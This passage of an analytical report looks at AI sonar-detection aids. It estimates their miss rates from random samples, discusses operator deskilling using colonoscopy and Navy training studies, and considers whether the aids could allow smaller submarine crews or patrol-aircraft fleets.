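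Brief sounds could be a particular problem. Magnan said in 2024 that the algorithms would eventually identify a pump starting up or a wrench falling in a hold, which implies they could not yet do so reliably. Such a noise might reveal a submarine. Routine traffic can matter too, because it may mask a fainter vessel, as it once masked *Karen*.

### Passages that nobody hears

An analyst who opens only the marked passages will not see a streak that the software failed to mark, though an operator on a live watch might still notice it. The 12 days recorded off Toulon contain 288 hours of sound. Two analysts working six eight-hour days could listen to at most 96 of those hours at normal speed. At least two-thirds would go unheard, although they could skim some of it as spectrograms.

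However, a miss ashore is easier to correct. As long as CIRA keeps the recording, it can run better software on it later or have an analyst recheck it after a tip from another source. When crews recorded only five minutes, they lost everything else. A miss in Toulon also carries no immediate risk of collision. The more likely harm is that a submarine's sound never enters the archive, so a crew that meets the same submarine a year later fails to recognise it.

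Because marked passages can wait, analysts can accept a lower alert threshold than a busy crew can. They still need to know how much the software misses, which they can estimate by listening to a random sample of the unmarked passages. If they instead pick passages that look promising, they will probably find more vessels per hour, but they can't scale the result up to the whole recording.

Suppose CIRA divides the 12 days into 17,280 one-minute passages. The software marks 864 of them, and analysts confirm a vessel of interest in 200. They also check 300 of the 16,416 unmarked passages and find such a vessel in three, or 1%. At that rate, the software would have missed about 164 passages and marked 200 of the roughly 364 that contain a vessel of interest, a hit rate of about 55%.

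The estimate is rough because it is based on only three finds. The table shows what different results would imply, using 95% statistical limits. Its figures are based on analysts needing two hours for each hour of sound, which is roughly the pace of the unaided analysis if both analysts worked seven-hour days throughout.

| Unmarked passages checked | Passages with a vessel of interest | Analyst time | Passages missed in the recording | Share of all such passages missed |
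|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 10 hours | Up to 164 | Up to 45% |
| 300 | 3 | 10 hours | 34 to 475 | 15% to 70% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 100 hours | Up to 16 | Up to 8% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 100 hours | 111 to 234 | 36% to 54% |

A sample of 300 unmarked passages can miss vessels of interest. If 1% of such passages contained one, there would still be about one chance in 20 that the sample contained none. Checking 3,000 passages gives a much firmer answer but takes about 14 analyst-days, more than the 10 to 12 that two analysts would spend on the marked passages.

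The centre could spread the checking over ten recordings, taking 300 passages from each and pooling the results. This would add ten hours to each job. The pooled average could hide poor performance in one kind of water, so it would help to keep separate totals for, say, coastal and deep-sea recordings. The centre would also have to start again whenever the software changed substantially.

Counting minutes can also mislead. A trawler that stays in range for two hours fills 120 one-minute passages, but the analyst can find it if the software marks just one. So before analysts call a passage a serious miss, they should check whether the software marked the same vessel elsewhere. A falling wrench fills only one passage, so a random sample will seldom include it. For sounds that brief, CIRA could insert old examples from its archive into new recordings and count how many the software marks.

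The analysts can also miss things in the sample, especially if they know the software has rejected a passage and so expect nothing in it. Mixing the sample with passages the software marked, without labels, would hide which ones it had rejected.

Having two analysts check the same sample separately also helps to estimate how many vessels were missed. Suppose the first finds eight vessels and the second finds six, including four of the first analyst's eight. The second analyst has found half of what the first one found. If the second analyst finds half of all the vessels in the sample, there are 12. The two have found ten between them, so they have probably both missed two. The true number is likely to be higher, because both will tend to miss the faintest vessels.

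Random checks would give analysts some practice at listening without the software's help and improve the software's training. If analysts label only the passages that one version marks, and developers train the next version on those labels, the new version will get no examples of the vessels that the old one missed. The random sample would supply some. CIRA would then need a fresh sample to test the new version, because a program usually does better on examples it was trained on.

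## Keeping detection skills when software finds the contacts

A sonar operator whose display draws a box around nearly every contact may get very little practice at listening without the software, while an analyst who checks unmarked passages at random gets some.

Unaided detection could get worse in three ways. Experienced operators may forget how to search without the software because they no longer practise it. New operators who have always had the software may never learn. Operators who do know how to search may do it less thoroughly because they expect the software to mark any contacts. Refresher training would help those who have forgotten, but it would do little to make operators search more thoroughly.

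### Telling the risks apart

An announced test without the software can show whether operators have forgotten how to detect contacts or have just stopped trying. Those who have stopped trying should do well, because they know that no alert box will appear and that they are being scored, while those who have forgotten will do badly however hard they try.

The navy can then use hidden artificial targets to measure detection on ordinary watches and compare the results with the test. Suppose an operator used to find 85% of faint contacts in tests and 70% on watch. If the watch figure drops to 50% and the test figure stays at 85%, the operator is probably searching less hard. If both figures drop, the operator has probably lost some skill. Some gap between the two figures is normal, as Mackie's experiments showed.

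The speed of recovery can also suggest whether an operator had stopped trying or had forgotten how to detect contacts. Effort can return as soon as the operator has a reason to search, whereas forgotten knowledge takes practice to rebuild.

Neither comparison works for new operators, because they have no earlier scores. Their results have to be compared with those of earlier recruits who reached the same stage without the software and took an equally difficult test. A navy therefore needs to record recruits' unaided scores before it introduces the software, because it can't collect them once every recruit trains with alerts.

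### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The closest measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for growths while withdrawing the camera. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box around a possible growth on the live video, much like the box sonar software draws around a streak.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced AI detection software at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of each procedure determined whether the software was used. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

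The comparison covered 1,443 procedures done without the software, 795 in roughly the three months before it arrived and 648 in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

However, this detection rate depends on the patients as well as the doctors. In the terms used earlier for sonar, it is roughly the prevalence of adenomas multiplied by the doctors' hit rate. If 40% of patients had adenomas throughout, the hit rate fell from 71% to 56%. If the hit rate instead stayed at 71%, the share of patients with adenomas fell from 40% to about 32%. The records cannot show which happened, because they do not include the adenomas that doctors missed.

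The mix of patients changed after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of procedures, with and without the software, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients in the unassisted group were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower in the later patients.

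The study could not adjust for anything missing from its records. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that these lacked withdrawal times, which show how long each doctor spent looking. The centres were doing almost three-quarters more procedures, so doctors may have been more rushed.

The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls. One went from 39.7% to 27.6%. Part of that fall could be due to chance, if the rate was unusually high in autumn and returned to normal in winter.

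When doctors used the software, they found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, slightly more than without it in the same months but less than before it was introduced. Fewer of the later patients may have had adenomas, or the doctors may have been searching less carefully all the time, with the software making up only some of the difference.

If using the software did make the doctors worse at working without it, a trial comparing assisted and unassisted procedures by the same doctors would exaggerate the benefit. A sonar trial could have the same problem if it measured unassisted performance by switching off the alerts for operators who had used them for months.

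A before-and-after study cannot show what would have happened without the software. Data from the same months at similar centres that did not introduce it could have provided an estimate. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials.

Even if the software caused the fall, forgetting seems an unlikely explanation. The doctors were still doing almost half of their procedures without it, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. They cite one experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when the software was on, and another in which doctors reading breast X-rays detected less when they expected help.

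The doctors also knew that no box would appear on days when the software was off. Reliance on the software could therefore explain the fall only if they had begun searching less thoroughly when it was on and kept doing so when it was off.

### A trial that took the software away

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without detection software, then with it, then without it again. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and six had done more than 1,000. The main measure was the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. (A polyp is any such growth, whether or not it is an adenoma.)

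| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last after the doctors stopped using the software, but they found no significant difference between the first and last periods in either group. Three of the experienced doctors got better and three got worse.

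The 36.3% may not reflect a lasting gain, because the doctors who did most of the procedures in the last period already had fairly high rates at the start. When the analysis adjusted for which doctor did each procedure, the odds of finding a polyp were almost unchanged. But it does not seem to have adjusted for differences between patients. In the last period, the less experienced doctors' patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes make finding a polyp more likely, so they could have hidden a small loss of skill.

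The results for the experienced doctors are also consistent with a loss. At the lower end of the confidence interval, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, a drop nearly as large as the one in Poland. The results of the two studies therefore differ less than their conclusions suggest.

The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the software is gone, but their trial was not designed to catch a brief dip. The experienced doctors did an average of 174 procedures each in the last period, so a detection rate six points lower in a doctor's first 20 would have reduced the average for the period by less than one point. Even a brief dip would matter for a sonar operator, who needs to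 be able to search as soon as the software fails.

We can learn little from either study about people who learn with the software from the beginning. Even the least experienced Norwegian doctors had done 100 colonoscopies before the trial. Their results are still a reason for caution, because months of seeing the software mark polyps did not clearly make them better at finding polyps by themselves. The trial had no comparison group that kept practising without the software, so we cannot tell whether the doctors would have improved without it.

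*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, relies on the Polish study for its evidence of lost unaided skill. Under the review's definitions, a single before-and-after study is only a "signal", a reason to investigate further. The Norwegian trial makes a large, lasting loss among experienced doctors less likely, but leaves the other possibilities open.

### How sonar differs from colonoscopy

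The Polish doctors found an adenoma in roughly one procedure in four, so a day without the software gave them real practice. A sonar operator could search unaided for weeks without a submarine coming within range. Merchant ships would provide some practice, but they are louder, and an operator can become very good at finding them without learning to notice the faint streak of a submarine.

Sonar crews also get less feedback than doctors. They often never learn what a contact was, whereas a laboratory can examine a growth that a doctor removes and report whether it was an adenoma.

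A colonoscopy also requires attention for a much shorter time than a sonar watch. In the Norwegian trial, the median time spent withdrawing the camera was about ten minutes. Sonar operators search for hours, so expecting the software's help may weaken their effort more than an endoscopist's.

Sonar operators may have less experience than the doctors. Kobus and Lewandowski surveyed 538 US Navy operators in *Critical Factors in Sonar Operation* and found that they averaged 6.4 years of experience, less than a quarter of the Polish doctors' average. These differences make the colonoscopy results a poor guide to the size of any effect in sonar. They also suggest that sonar operators would get less useful practice from simply switching off their alerts than doctors would from switching off theirs.

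van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published response to the Polish study under the same title, argue that some loss of practice is acceptable. When software reliably takes over part of a task, people can spend their effort elsewhere, as they did after calculators arrived. A sonar operator who spends less time searching may spend more time classifying, and become better at it. The argument is weaker for searching itself, because the operator's own search is the main chance of finding a contact that the software has missed.

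### How sonar skills fade

Three US Navy studies from 1983 measured how well airborne sonar operators retained their skills. All participants worked, or were training to work, on the S-3A, a carrier-based anti-submarine aircraft. They analysed lofargrams, which are pictures of the frequencies in a sound over time.

In *Estimating Skill Degradation for Aviation Antisubmarine Warfare Operators (AWs)*, Wetzel, Konoske and Montague (1983) tested 20 students at the end of a four-week course in acoustic analysis, then again after 25 days without practice. Scores for analysing lofargrams fell from 87% to 76%, and scores for following a systematic procedure fell from 77% to 61%. Calculation scores fell the most, from 81% to 56%.

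Classification scores fell from 85% to 74%, a drop that was not statistically significant with so few students. The scores may also have been inflated, because the school had a limited library of lofargrams and students said they had recognised some of them and remembered the answers. Wetzel and colleagues recommended testing people on recordings from a different library.

Wetzel, Konoske and Montague (1983) followed the loss further in a larger study, *Estimating Skill Loss Throughout a Navy Technical Training Pipeline*. They tested 154 students, with a different group at each of four points. Students arriving for the analysis course, about two months after their previous school, classified 29% of targets correctly. Those finishing it classified 84% correctly. Students tested a month later, after lessons on operating the equipment, classified 75% correctly, and those at the end of operator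 training, 16 weeks after the analysis course, classified 35% correctly.

If the groups were otherwise similar, the students had lost about nine-tenths of their improvement from the course. They had continued to use a sonar simulator and train with aircrews, but their instructors mostly corrected how they operated the equipment and worked with the crew. The students rarely practised analysis or got feedback on it.

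An operator who spends a watch opening and closing alert boxes could similarly be busy at the console without practising the search. This is an inference, since none of these students used automated alerts. They were also beginners, who are likely to forget faster than experts.

Experienced operators did much better. For *Estimating Skill Degradation for Aviation Antisubmarine Warfare Operators (AWs)*, Konoske, Wetzel and Montague (1983) surveyed 42 operators who were about to take a quarterly exam. The 23 who took the lofargram part scored 77% on classification. Since the previous exam, about three-quarters of the 42 had never gone more than four weeks without analysing and classifying sounds, and 31% studied or practised for more than ten hours a week. After a wrong classification, 62% usually or always received feedback on their analysis.

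These operators flew the type of aircraft the students were training for, so they had probably relearned in their squadrons what they had forgotten during training. The exams were different, however, and the experienced group may have excluded people who had done badly and left.

Sonar technicians on surface ships had less practice and poorer feedback than airborne operators, and their test scores were very low. This fits with practice and feedback preserving skill, but the ship technicians had also received weaker initial training. Konoske and colleagues could not test whether airborne operators who practised more scored higher, because the operators' answers about practice and their scores varied too little.

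The 1983 tests measured analysis and classification, not whether an operator would notice a faint contact. Those abilities may not decline together. Russotti and Greeb found almost no relationship between submarine operators' years of experience and the faintest sound they could detect. Operators who rely on software may still hear a faint sound when they listen for it but forget how to identify its source. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

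### What operators say about training

Kobus and Lewandowski's respondents all had at least a year at sea. On a five-point scale of importance to the job, they rated experience at sea 4.0 on average and school training 3.5. They rated the ability to stay alert highest, at 4.6.

Realism was the most common answer when the survey asked what training should include, but only 31 of a random sample of 200 operators gave it. Another 25 wanted experience at sea. Surface operators also asked for real equipment and more general knowledge, such as physics and mathematics. Operators know which parts of their training felt useful, but their answers don't show whether those parts improved detection.

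Operators may gain less experience at sea than they once did. Schuler and Holmes, describing US Navy training software developed in 1994, say that deployments and encounters had fallen while training requirements had grown. Stottler Henke, which sells training software, argues in *AAITS Teaches Undersea Acoustic Analysis to Navy Sonar Technicians* that expert analysis requires practice on many recordings under the guidance of experienced analysts. That guidance could become scarce as the operators who learned without automated alerts retire.

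### A practice schedule

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular work with the software switched off, and separate checks of performance with and without it. In a letter published with theirs, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend similar sessions for trainees. But the Polish doctors already worked without the software almost half the time. If the software caused their detection rate to fall, that much unaided work did not prevent it, and if something else was the cause, the study gives no evidence that they needed unaided sessions. So a navy shouldn't assume that switching off the alerts will be enough to preserve operators' skills.

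Unaided practice is probably more useful when operators find out what they missed. A navy could hide the boxes on one operator's display for an hour while the supervisor continues to see them. Afterward, the operator would compare their contacts with the software's, which would reveal some of the operator's misses and perhaps some of the software's. The supervisor would still pass on urgent alerts, so the crew would keep the protection those alerts provide.

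Recordings with known answers are a more reliable check on an operator's detections than the software's alerts, which can be wrong. They can include submarines that an operator may not meet for years, and instructors can choose examples that the software tends to miss. Some recordings must contain no targets, because otherwise an operator could get a perfect score by reporting everything.

New operators should reach a minimum score without the software before they start using it on watch. A sensible pass mark would be based on qualified operators' scores from before the software arrived. The test also has to be long enough to distinguish weak operators from strong ones. The 1983 tests used five lofargrams. If the pass mark is 80%, an operator who detects only 70% of targets has a 53% chance of getting at least four out of five. The chance of passing falls to 24% with 20 targets and 8% with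 50. An operator who detects 90% would pass the 50-target test 99% of the time.

The right interval between practice sessions is uncertain. CNA, a US research organisation, reported that the Navy's estimates of how much training units need to stay current came from expert judgment. Students lost a noticeable amount of skill in 25 days, which suggests that beginners should practise more often than once a month. Experienced operators can probably wait longer.

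The following schedule is a starting point that a navy could adjust as results came in.

| Practice or check | Starting point | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum score before using the aid | 50 unfamiliar recordings with targets and 50 without | Inference. The studies described here did not compare pass marks |
| Recorded targets with answers | Every two weeks for new operators, monthly for experienced ones | Partly tested. Artificial targets with feedback improved detection during watches, but the intervals are inference |
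| Unaided search | One hour a week on a live display, followed by a comparison with the software's alerts | Inference. Doctors have recommended unaided sessions, but the colonoscopy studies did not test them as a remedy |
| Repeat of the unaided test | Every three months, with new recordings | The US Navy used a quarterly exam, but Konoske and colleagues did not test whether the exam itself preserved skill |
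| Hidden targets on ordinary watches | Enough to compare each operator's results with the unaided test | Partly tested. Researchers have used artificial targets to measure detection, but not to separate lost skill from reduced effort after using alerts |

The hour of unaided search and the recorded targets would take much less time than many of the airborne operators in 1983 already spent studying. That time may still be hard to find on a submarine, where Kobus and Lewandowski's respondents complained of drills and lack of sleep. A tired operator who loses another hour of rest to practice could perform worse on the next watch, so practice should replace some other duty.

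A qualified operator who fails a repeat test needs more practice but should keep the software in the meantime. Without it, one of the weakest searchers would be standing watch with less help than the other operators.

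## Whether fewer operators or aircraft can cover the same sea

Detection software is supposed to save operators' time, but unaided practice and random checks take up time too. A navy could instead use the saved time to send fewer operators to sea, or to have each aircraft crew listen to more buoys and so manage with fewer aircraft. Both plans depend on whether searching for contacts is what limits the crew now.

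### Seven people instead of nine

Stanton and Roberts tested a smaller crew in their simulator study *Better Together*. Nine serving Royal Navy submariners first worked in the usual layout, with a separate sound room. Many months later, the same team with a different commander ran the same scenarios in a single room, where the sonar operators sat beside the motion analysts. For the reduced-crew version, the researchers kept the single room but removed one of the two sonar operators and one of the two analysts.

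The experiment shows what a smaller crew can do with existing equipment, because no new automation replaced the missing pair. Alerts might have improved the result.

Each version had six scenarios of about 45 minutes: returning to periscope depth, working close to the shore and tracking a particular vessel while submerged, each at low and high demand. The high-demand scenarios had more contacts, with more complicated behaviour. The researchers counted tasks such as classifying a contact or refining the estimate of its course, speed and range.

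| Scenario | Separate rooms, nine people | One room, nine people | One room, seven people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to periscope depth, low demand | 37 | 37 | 31 |
| Return to periscope depth, high demand | 50 | 77 | 44 |
| Inshore, low demand | 70 | 87 (88) | 71 |
| Inshore, high demand | 70 (88) | 94 | 89 (95) |
| Tracking, low demand | 82 | 71 | 69 |
| Tracking, high demand | 77 (80) | 108 | 62 (65) |

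Five of the 18 totals in the accepted manuscript do not match the task counts listed above them. The figures in brackets are the sums of those counts, and readers who need exact numbers can check the journal's final version. The errors affect at least one finding. In the high-demand inshore scenario, moving everyone into one room added 24 tasks according to the printed totals, but only six according to the individual counts.

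The smaller crew struggled most with high-demand tracking. It completed about 40% fewer tasks than a nine-person crew in the same layout, and about 20% fewer than a nine-person crew in the old layout. The crew was only 22% smaller, but it had lost half of its sonar operators and half of its analysts.

The remaining sonar operator nearly kept up in this scenario, as detections, designations, classifications and speed estimates fell only from 37 to 30. The larger drops came later in the process, where the team refined its solutions 3 times instead of 19, steered the submarine 10 times instead of 19, and checked that bearings had arrived 5 times instead of 12. These three tasks account for about three-quarters of the total drop.

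This weakens the case for replacing a sonar operator with an alert. An alert helps to find contacts, which the smaller crew still did fairly well, but it does not refine a solution when a ship changes course. Software that also estimated course, speed and range might make up for more of the lost work, though operators would have to check those estimates too.

However, the team had refined its solutions only four times in the old layout, so the smaller crew mostly lost an improvement that the single room had brought. A navy that made both changes could end up roughly where it started, at least on this measure.

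Task counts do not measure accuracy, because a team that gets a solution right at once will refine it less often than a team that starts with a bad one. The counts also do not show how many vessels the team found. The high-demand return to periscope depth had 12 contacts, and the smaller crew's record shows two sonar detections, five classifications and seven solutions. One recorded detection must sometimes have covered several vessels, or the record missed some detections, unless the team classified vessels it had not detected.

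In the same scenario, the smaller crew steered a safe course ten times, against seven for the full crew in the same room and two in the old layout. Stanton and Roberts suggest that the officer of the watch may have trusted the picture of surrounding ships more, or may have steered away from groups of contacts that the team could not process. If the second explanation is right, the smaller crew stayed safe partly by avoiding busy water. That is sensible for a submarine on passage, but a submarine searching for another one may need to enter that water.

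The smaller crew also seems to have left out a safety step. Before coming up, a submarine usually turns so that its sonar can listen to the blind area behind it. The researchers recorded one such check in every return to periscope depth except the smaller crew's low-demand return. A single run is not enough to tell whether the crew forgot the check, thought it unnecessary or did it without the researchers recording it.

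Stanton and Roberts studied only one team, so they could not use statistical tests. The submariners had also seen the scenarios before, which may have helped them in the later versions. Six 45-minute runs with breaks are weak evidence of how seven people would cope after three weeks at sea.

### The studies with ten teams

*The effects of team co-location and reduced crewing on team communication characteristics* (Roberts, Stanton and colleagues, 2019) repeated the tracking scenarios with ten teams for each arrangement. Even with the reduced crew, teams in the single room completed significantly more tasks than teams in the old layout. This seems to be the opposite of the result with serving submariners, where seven people did less than nine had done in separate rooms.

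The difference may come from who took part. Roberts, Stanton and Parnell (2019) explain in *Optimising the design and functionality of submarine control rooms* that each study in the programme used one team of serving submariners and nine teams of novices from industry and the university. The novices had eight hours of training, and may gain more from sitting beside the colleague whose information they need. Experienced submariners may already have ways of working around the wall between them, so losing two colleagues could harm their performance more than the new room improves it.

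Neither explanation has been tested. The reduced crew did more than the full crew, but it also worked in a better room, so the comparison combines two changes. To learn what the missing crew members had contributed, a navy needs to compare the two crew sizes in the same room.

*Block off* (Stanton and Roberts, 2020) is the corresponding study of the return to periscope depth, again with ten teams. The smaller crews communicated more among themselves and shed tasks when demand was high. These findings fit the serving team's results better, and they also fit the difference between the two operations. A submarine coming up has to know about every ship nearby, including many it could ignore while tracking one vessel at depth.

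A later review, *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, says that the single room and a circular layout from the same programme significantly improved team performance. That summary is generous, because the studies counted tasks and messages. Both ten-team studies recommend further research with objective measures of performance, such as whether the team estimated a ship's range correctly.

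It is still reasonable to think the old layout wasted people's time. According to Roberts, Stanton and Parnell, a speed estimate could take more than 15 minutes to get from a sonar operator into the analyst's solution when the people in between were busy. They removed the second operator and the second analyst because these duplicated other posts and had completed the fewest tasks in the earlier studies. However, an operator who completes few tasks may have plenty to report but be waiting to speak to the sonar controller.

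Low workload figures in a trial of alerts may mean that the software has saved operators work, or that contacts are waiting for the controller's attention. Removing an operator makes sense in the first case, but in the second a navy should deal with the bottleneck before deciding how many operators it needs.

### How many bunks one post takes

A submarine has to fill its control-room posts day and night. If the crew works in three watches, each post takes three people, so removing one sonar operator and one analyst from every watch would save six bunks. Smaller watches therefore appeal to submarine designers, because every bunk takes up space in the hull.

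Felstead (2019), in *How low can you go?*, works out how far the idea could go. He heads the human factors department at BAE Systems Submarines, part of a company that helps to design and build British submarines. Attack submarines now carry more than 100 people. His theoretical minimum for a future one is 27:

| Role | People |
|---|---|
| Commanding officer | 1 |
| Officer of the watch | 3 |
| Sensors | 3 |
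| Tactical picture | 3 |
| Communications | 3 |
| Navigator | 3 |
| Submarine controller | 3 |
| Engineers | 6 |
| Chefs | 2 |

One person per watch would look after the sensors, and another would maintain the picture of surrounding vessels. Software would interpret the sensor data and compile much of that picture. Felstead considers a crew of 27 highly unlikely and doubts that it could cope with a long emergency, but he expects that technology and changes in naval organisation could allow very large reductions in crew size.

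Such a crew would have little slack at the sensor post. Three people sharing 24 hours would each stand eight hours of watch a day, with nobody to swap places with during a watch. If one fell ill, the other two would each have to stand 12 hours. Nobody would be searching the display while the person on watch was checking an alert. At the loose alert setting in the earlier invented example, that would be 42% of the watch.

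The strict setting would reduce that to about 5%, but the software would miss more targets. With two operators, a navy can use a fairly loose threshold and still have someone searching. It therefore has to choose crew size and the alert threshold together.

The sonar workload may not determine the size of the crew. Felstead points out that safety plans traditionally rely on people to step in when equipment fails, fight fires and control damage. In a made-up example, a submarine needs 94 people to fill its watches and 100 to deal with a serious fire. Removing six watchkeepers would reduce the first number to 88, but the submarine would still need 100 people for a fire. To reduce the crew, the navy would also have to install equipment that replaces some of the firefighters.

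Felstead also wants submariners to qualify ashore, so that submarines no longer have to carry trainees. This would free bunks, but operators told Kobus and Lewandowski that they valued experience at sea more than school training. Felstead acknowledges that newly qualified operators would still need supervision on their first patrols, but a watch with only one sensor operator has no other sensor operator to supervise them.

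The savings are uncertain too. Felstead writes that a small crew is not necessarily the cheapest option once the cost of the technology is included. Equipment that can run without a manual fallback costs a lot to develop and prove, and new classes of submarine are often more than a decade apart. He recommends trying new technology on existing submarines first. This would also let a navy measure how much work sonar alerts save while the original crew is still on board.

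### AI on patrol aircraft

A country might also need fewer flights or fewer aircraft if one crew could search the area that now takes two. Australia, Britain and the United States are developing software for their P-8A Poseidon patrol aircraft under AUKUS, and trials of that software are an obvious place to look for evidence.

Britain's defence science laboratory announced in December 2023 that British algorithms had processed data on US patrol aircraft for the first time (Dstl, 2023). An Australian navy team began its AUKUS work with an algorithm for sonobuoy signals (Australian Department of Defence, 2024). The partners then tested new versions of the algorithms against each other during Black Widow, a US Navy exercise, in March 2025.

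AI first flew aboard an Australian P-8A during Exercise Talisman Sabre in July 2025. The Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025) says the AI worked live within the aircraft's systems. Wing Commander Kate Conroy, who leads work on responsible AI for an air force innovation group, called the AI "a helper, not a decider" and said the operators were always in control.

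Captain Adam Allica, who leads the Australian military's part in the project, said the models would let crews locate and identify adversaries faster than human operators could alone. An Australian Department of Defence summary of AUKUS trials makes the same claim about submarines. Neither account gives a time, a number of submarines or a miss rate.

Faster detection also does not necessarily let a crew search more sea. If the software recognises a submarine within range of a buoy ten minutes sooner, the crew has more time to follow it. But most of the sea contains no submarine, and there the crew saves time only if it can conclude sooner that an area is empty. It can do that only if it trusts the absence of an alert, which requires a low and well-measured miss rate.

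The same question arises with SensorMAX, Lockheed Martin's system for helicopters. A company engineer told Fabey that in an early test against a standard training target, the system shortened the initial detection phase by seven and a half minutes, more than the five or so the company had expected. A submarine doing 10 knots travels about 2.3 kilometres in that time, so detecting it sooner could make it much easier to track. But the engineer did not say how long detection had taken before, and seven and a half minutes could be half of a 15-minute search or an eighth of an hour-long one.

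Britain had not flown the AUKUS algorithms on its own P-8As by June 2026. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS* (2026), a written answer to Parliament on 2 June, said that the partners had developed algorithms for their P-8 aircraft. A member of Parliament then asked whether the Royal Air Force had used AI on its P-8s. In the ministry's reply of 10 June, *Boeing P-8* (2026), the minister Luke Pollard said that the algorithms were "planned to be flown" on them. Britain was meanwhile receiving data and lessons from its partners' flights. A short note by the Royal Australian Air Force also says that the Royal Air Force has not yet deployed the algorithms.

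Britain supplied algorithms that ran on American aircraft data in 2023, but two and a half years later it was still waiting to use the shared software on its own aircraft, which suggests that getting an algorithm into service takes more than developing it.

Australia's defence industry minister was more definite about the benefits. In an interview reported in Bourke's *AUKUS is working, we can already hunt Chinese subs better*, he said that sharing algorithms had made the partners' P-8 fleets more effective, but he did not say that the partners needed fewer aircraft.

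So far, there seems to be no documented case of acoustic alerts allowing a country to cut its crews or its fleet. None of these governments has reported one, nor has Lockheed Martin, and Fabey writes that the US Navy is not discussing immediate plans for new anti-submarine technology. Secrecy could hide some gains in performance, but retiring several large aircraft would be harder to hide.

### Why twice as many buoys may not mean twice the coverage

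A crew can search only with buoys that are in the water, within radio reach and under someone's attention. The number of buoys it can use at once is the smallest of three numbers:

buoys in use = the smallest of (buoys the operators can monitor, buoys the aircraft can receive, buoys working in the water)

In this example with invented numbers, an aircraft can receive signals from 40 buoys, but its operators can monitor only 32 without help, so the crew uses 32. An automated aid doubles the number the operators can monitor to 64, but the crew can use only the 40 that the aircraft can receive. If each buoy covers the same area and the areas do not overlap, coverage rises by only 25%.

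Lockheed Martin claims that a helicopter crew can manage eight feeds instead of four, but whether the crew can then search twice as much sea also depends on the helicopter's buoys and radio.

Suppose the aircraft in the example can receive 40 buoys and has two operators, each able to monitor 16 buoys without the aid and 32 with it. With the aid, they could monitor 24 more buoys than the aircraft can receive. The commander can use this spare capacity to reduce the crew or to examine contacts more carefully, but cannot get the full benefit of both. One operator could cover the original 32 buoys alone, with no time to spare. Two operators could cover 40 buoys and have over a third of their time left for listening more closely to doubtful contacts.

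A limited supply of buoys can reduce the 25% gain. Suppose the aircraft spends six hours in the search area and each buoy's battery lasts four hours. Keeping 32 buoys working throughout takes 64, because the crew has to replace them all after four hours. Keeping 40 working takes 80. If the aircraft carries 70, the crew can use 40 buoys for the first four hours but only 30 for the last two. This gives 220 buoy-hours, compared with 192 without the aid, a gain of about 15%. For the last two hours, the aircraft covers slightly less sea than it did without the aid.

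Checking alerts also reduces the gain in detections. In the earlier threshold example, monitoring 25% more feeds with the same hour of checking would lower the software's hit rate from 79% to about 76%. The expected number of flagged targets would then rise by about 21% rather than 25%, even with enough buoys.

Following up a promising alert uses buoys and radio channels as well as the operator's time. To confirm a possible submarine and work out where it is going, the crew may have to fly over and drop more buoys around it. If it drops eight, only 32 of the 40 radio channels are left for the wider search, which shrinks to its original size until the follow-up ends. If the contact turns out to be a fishing boat, the crew has also used eight buoys that it might have wanted later.

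### From coverage to fleet size

A fleet planner also has to count the aircraft that are not searching. Suppose each aircraft flies two hours to the area, searches for six and flies two hours home. Refuelling, maintenance and preparation take another 14 hours. Each aircraft therefore searches for six hours in every 24, so a country needs four aircraft to keep one over the area at all times.

If the country wants to keep one aircraft over one area, it still needs four, even if detection software lets each one monitor twice as many buoys. The software does not shorten the flight or the maintenance, or let crews fly longer without rest.

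Fewer aircraft can cover the same area when it is large enough to need several at once. Suppose a country wants 160 buoys working at all times. At 32 buoys per aircraft, it needs five aircraft in the air, and therefore a fleet of 20. Raising the number of buoys per aircraft by 25%, to 40, reduces this to four in the air and a fleet of 16.

But if the buoy supply limits the gain to 15%, each aircraft keeps an average of about 37 buoys working. Four aircraft then provide 147 of the 160 buoys needed, so the country still needs a fifth and the fleet stays at 20, although the extra coverage is useful. Small changes in buoy supply can therefore determine whether the software saves four aircraft or none.

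A smaller fleet also loses more of its search when an aircraft breaks down: 25% with four in the air, compared with 20% with five. The remaining aircraft cannot easily make up for the loss by monitoring more buoys, because they are already using every radio channel.

One helicopter monitoring eight buoys handles as many feeds as two helicopters monitoring four each. But two helicopters can search areas far apart, or one can investigate a contact while the other continues the search. If one has to return for fuel, the other can stay. A planner who compares fleets only by the number of feeds they can monitor will overlook these advantages.

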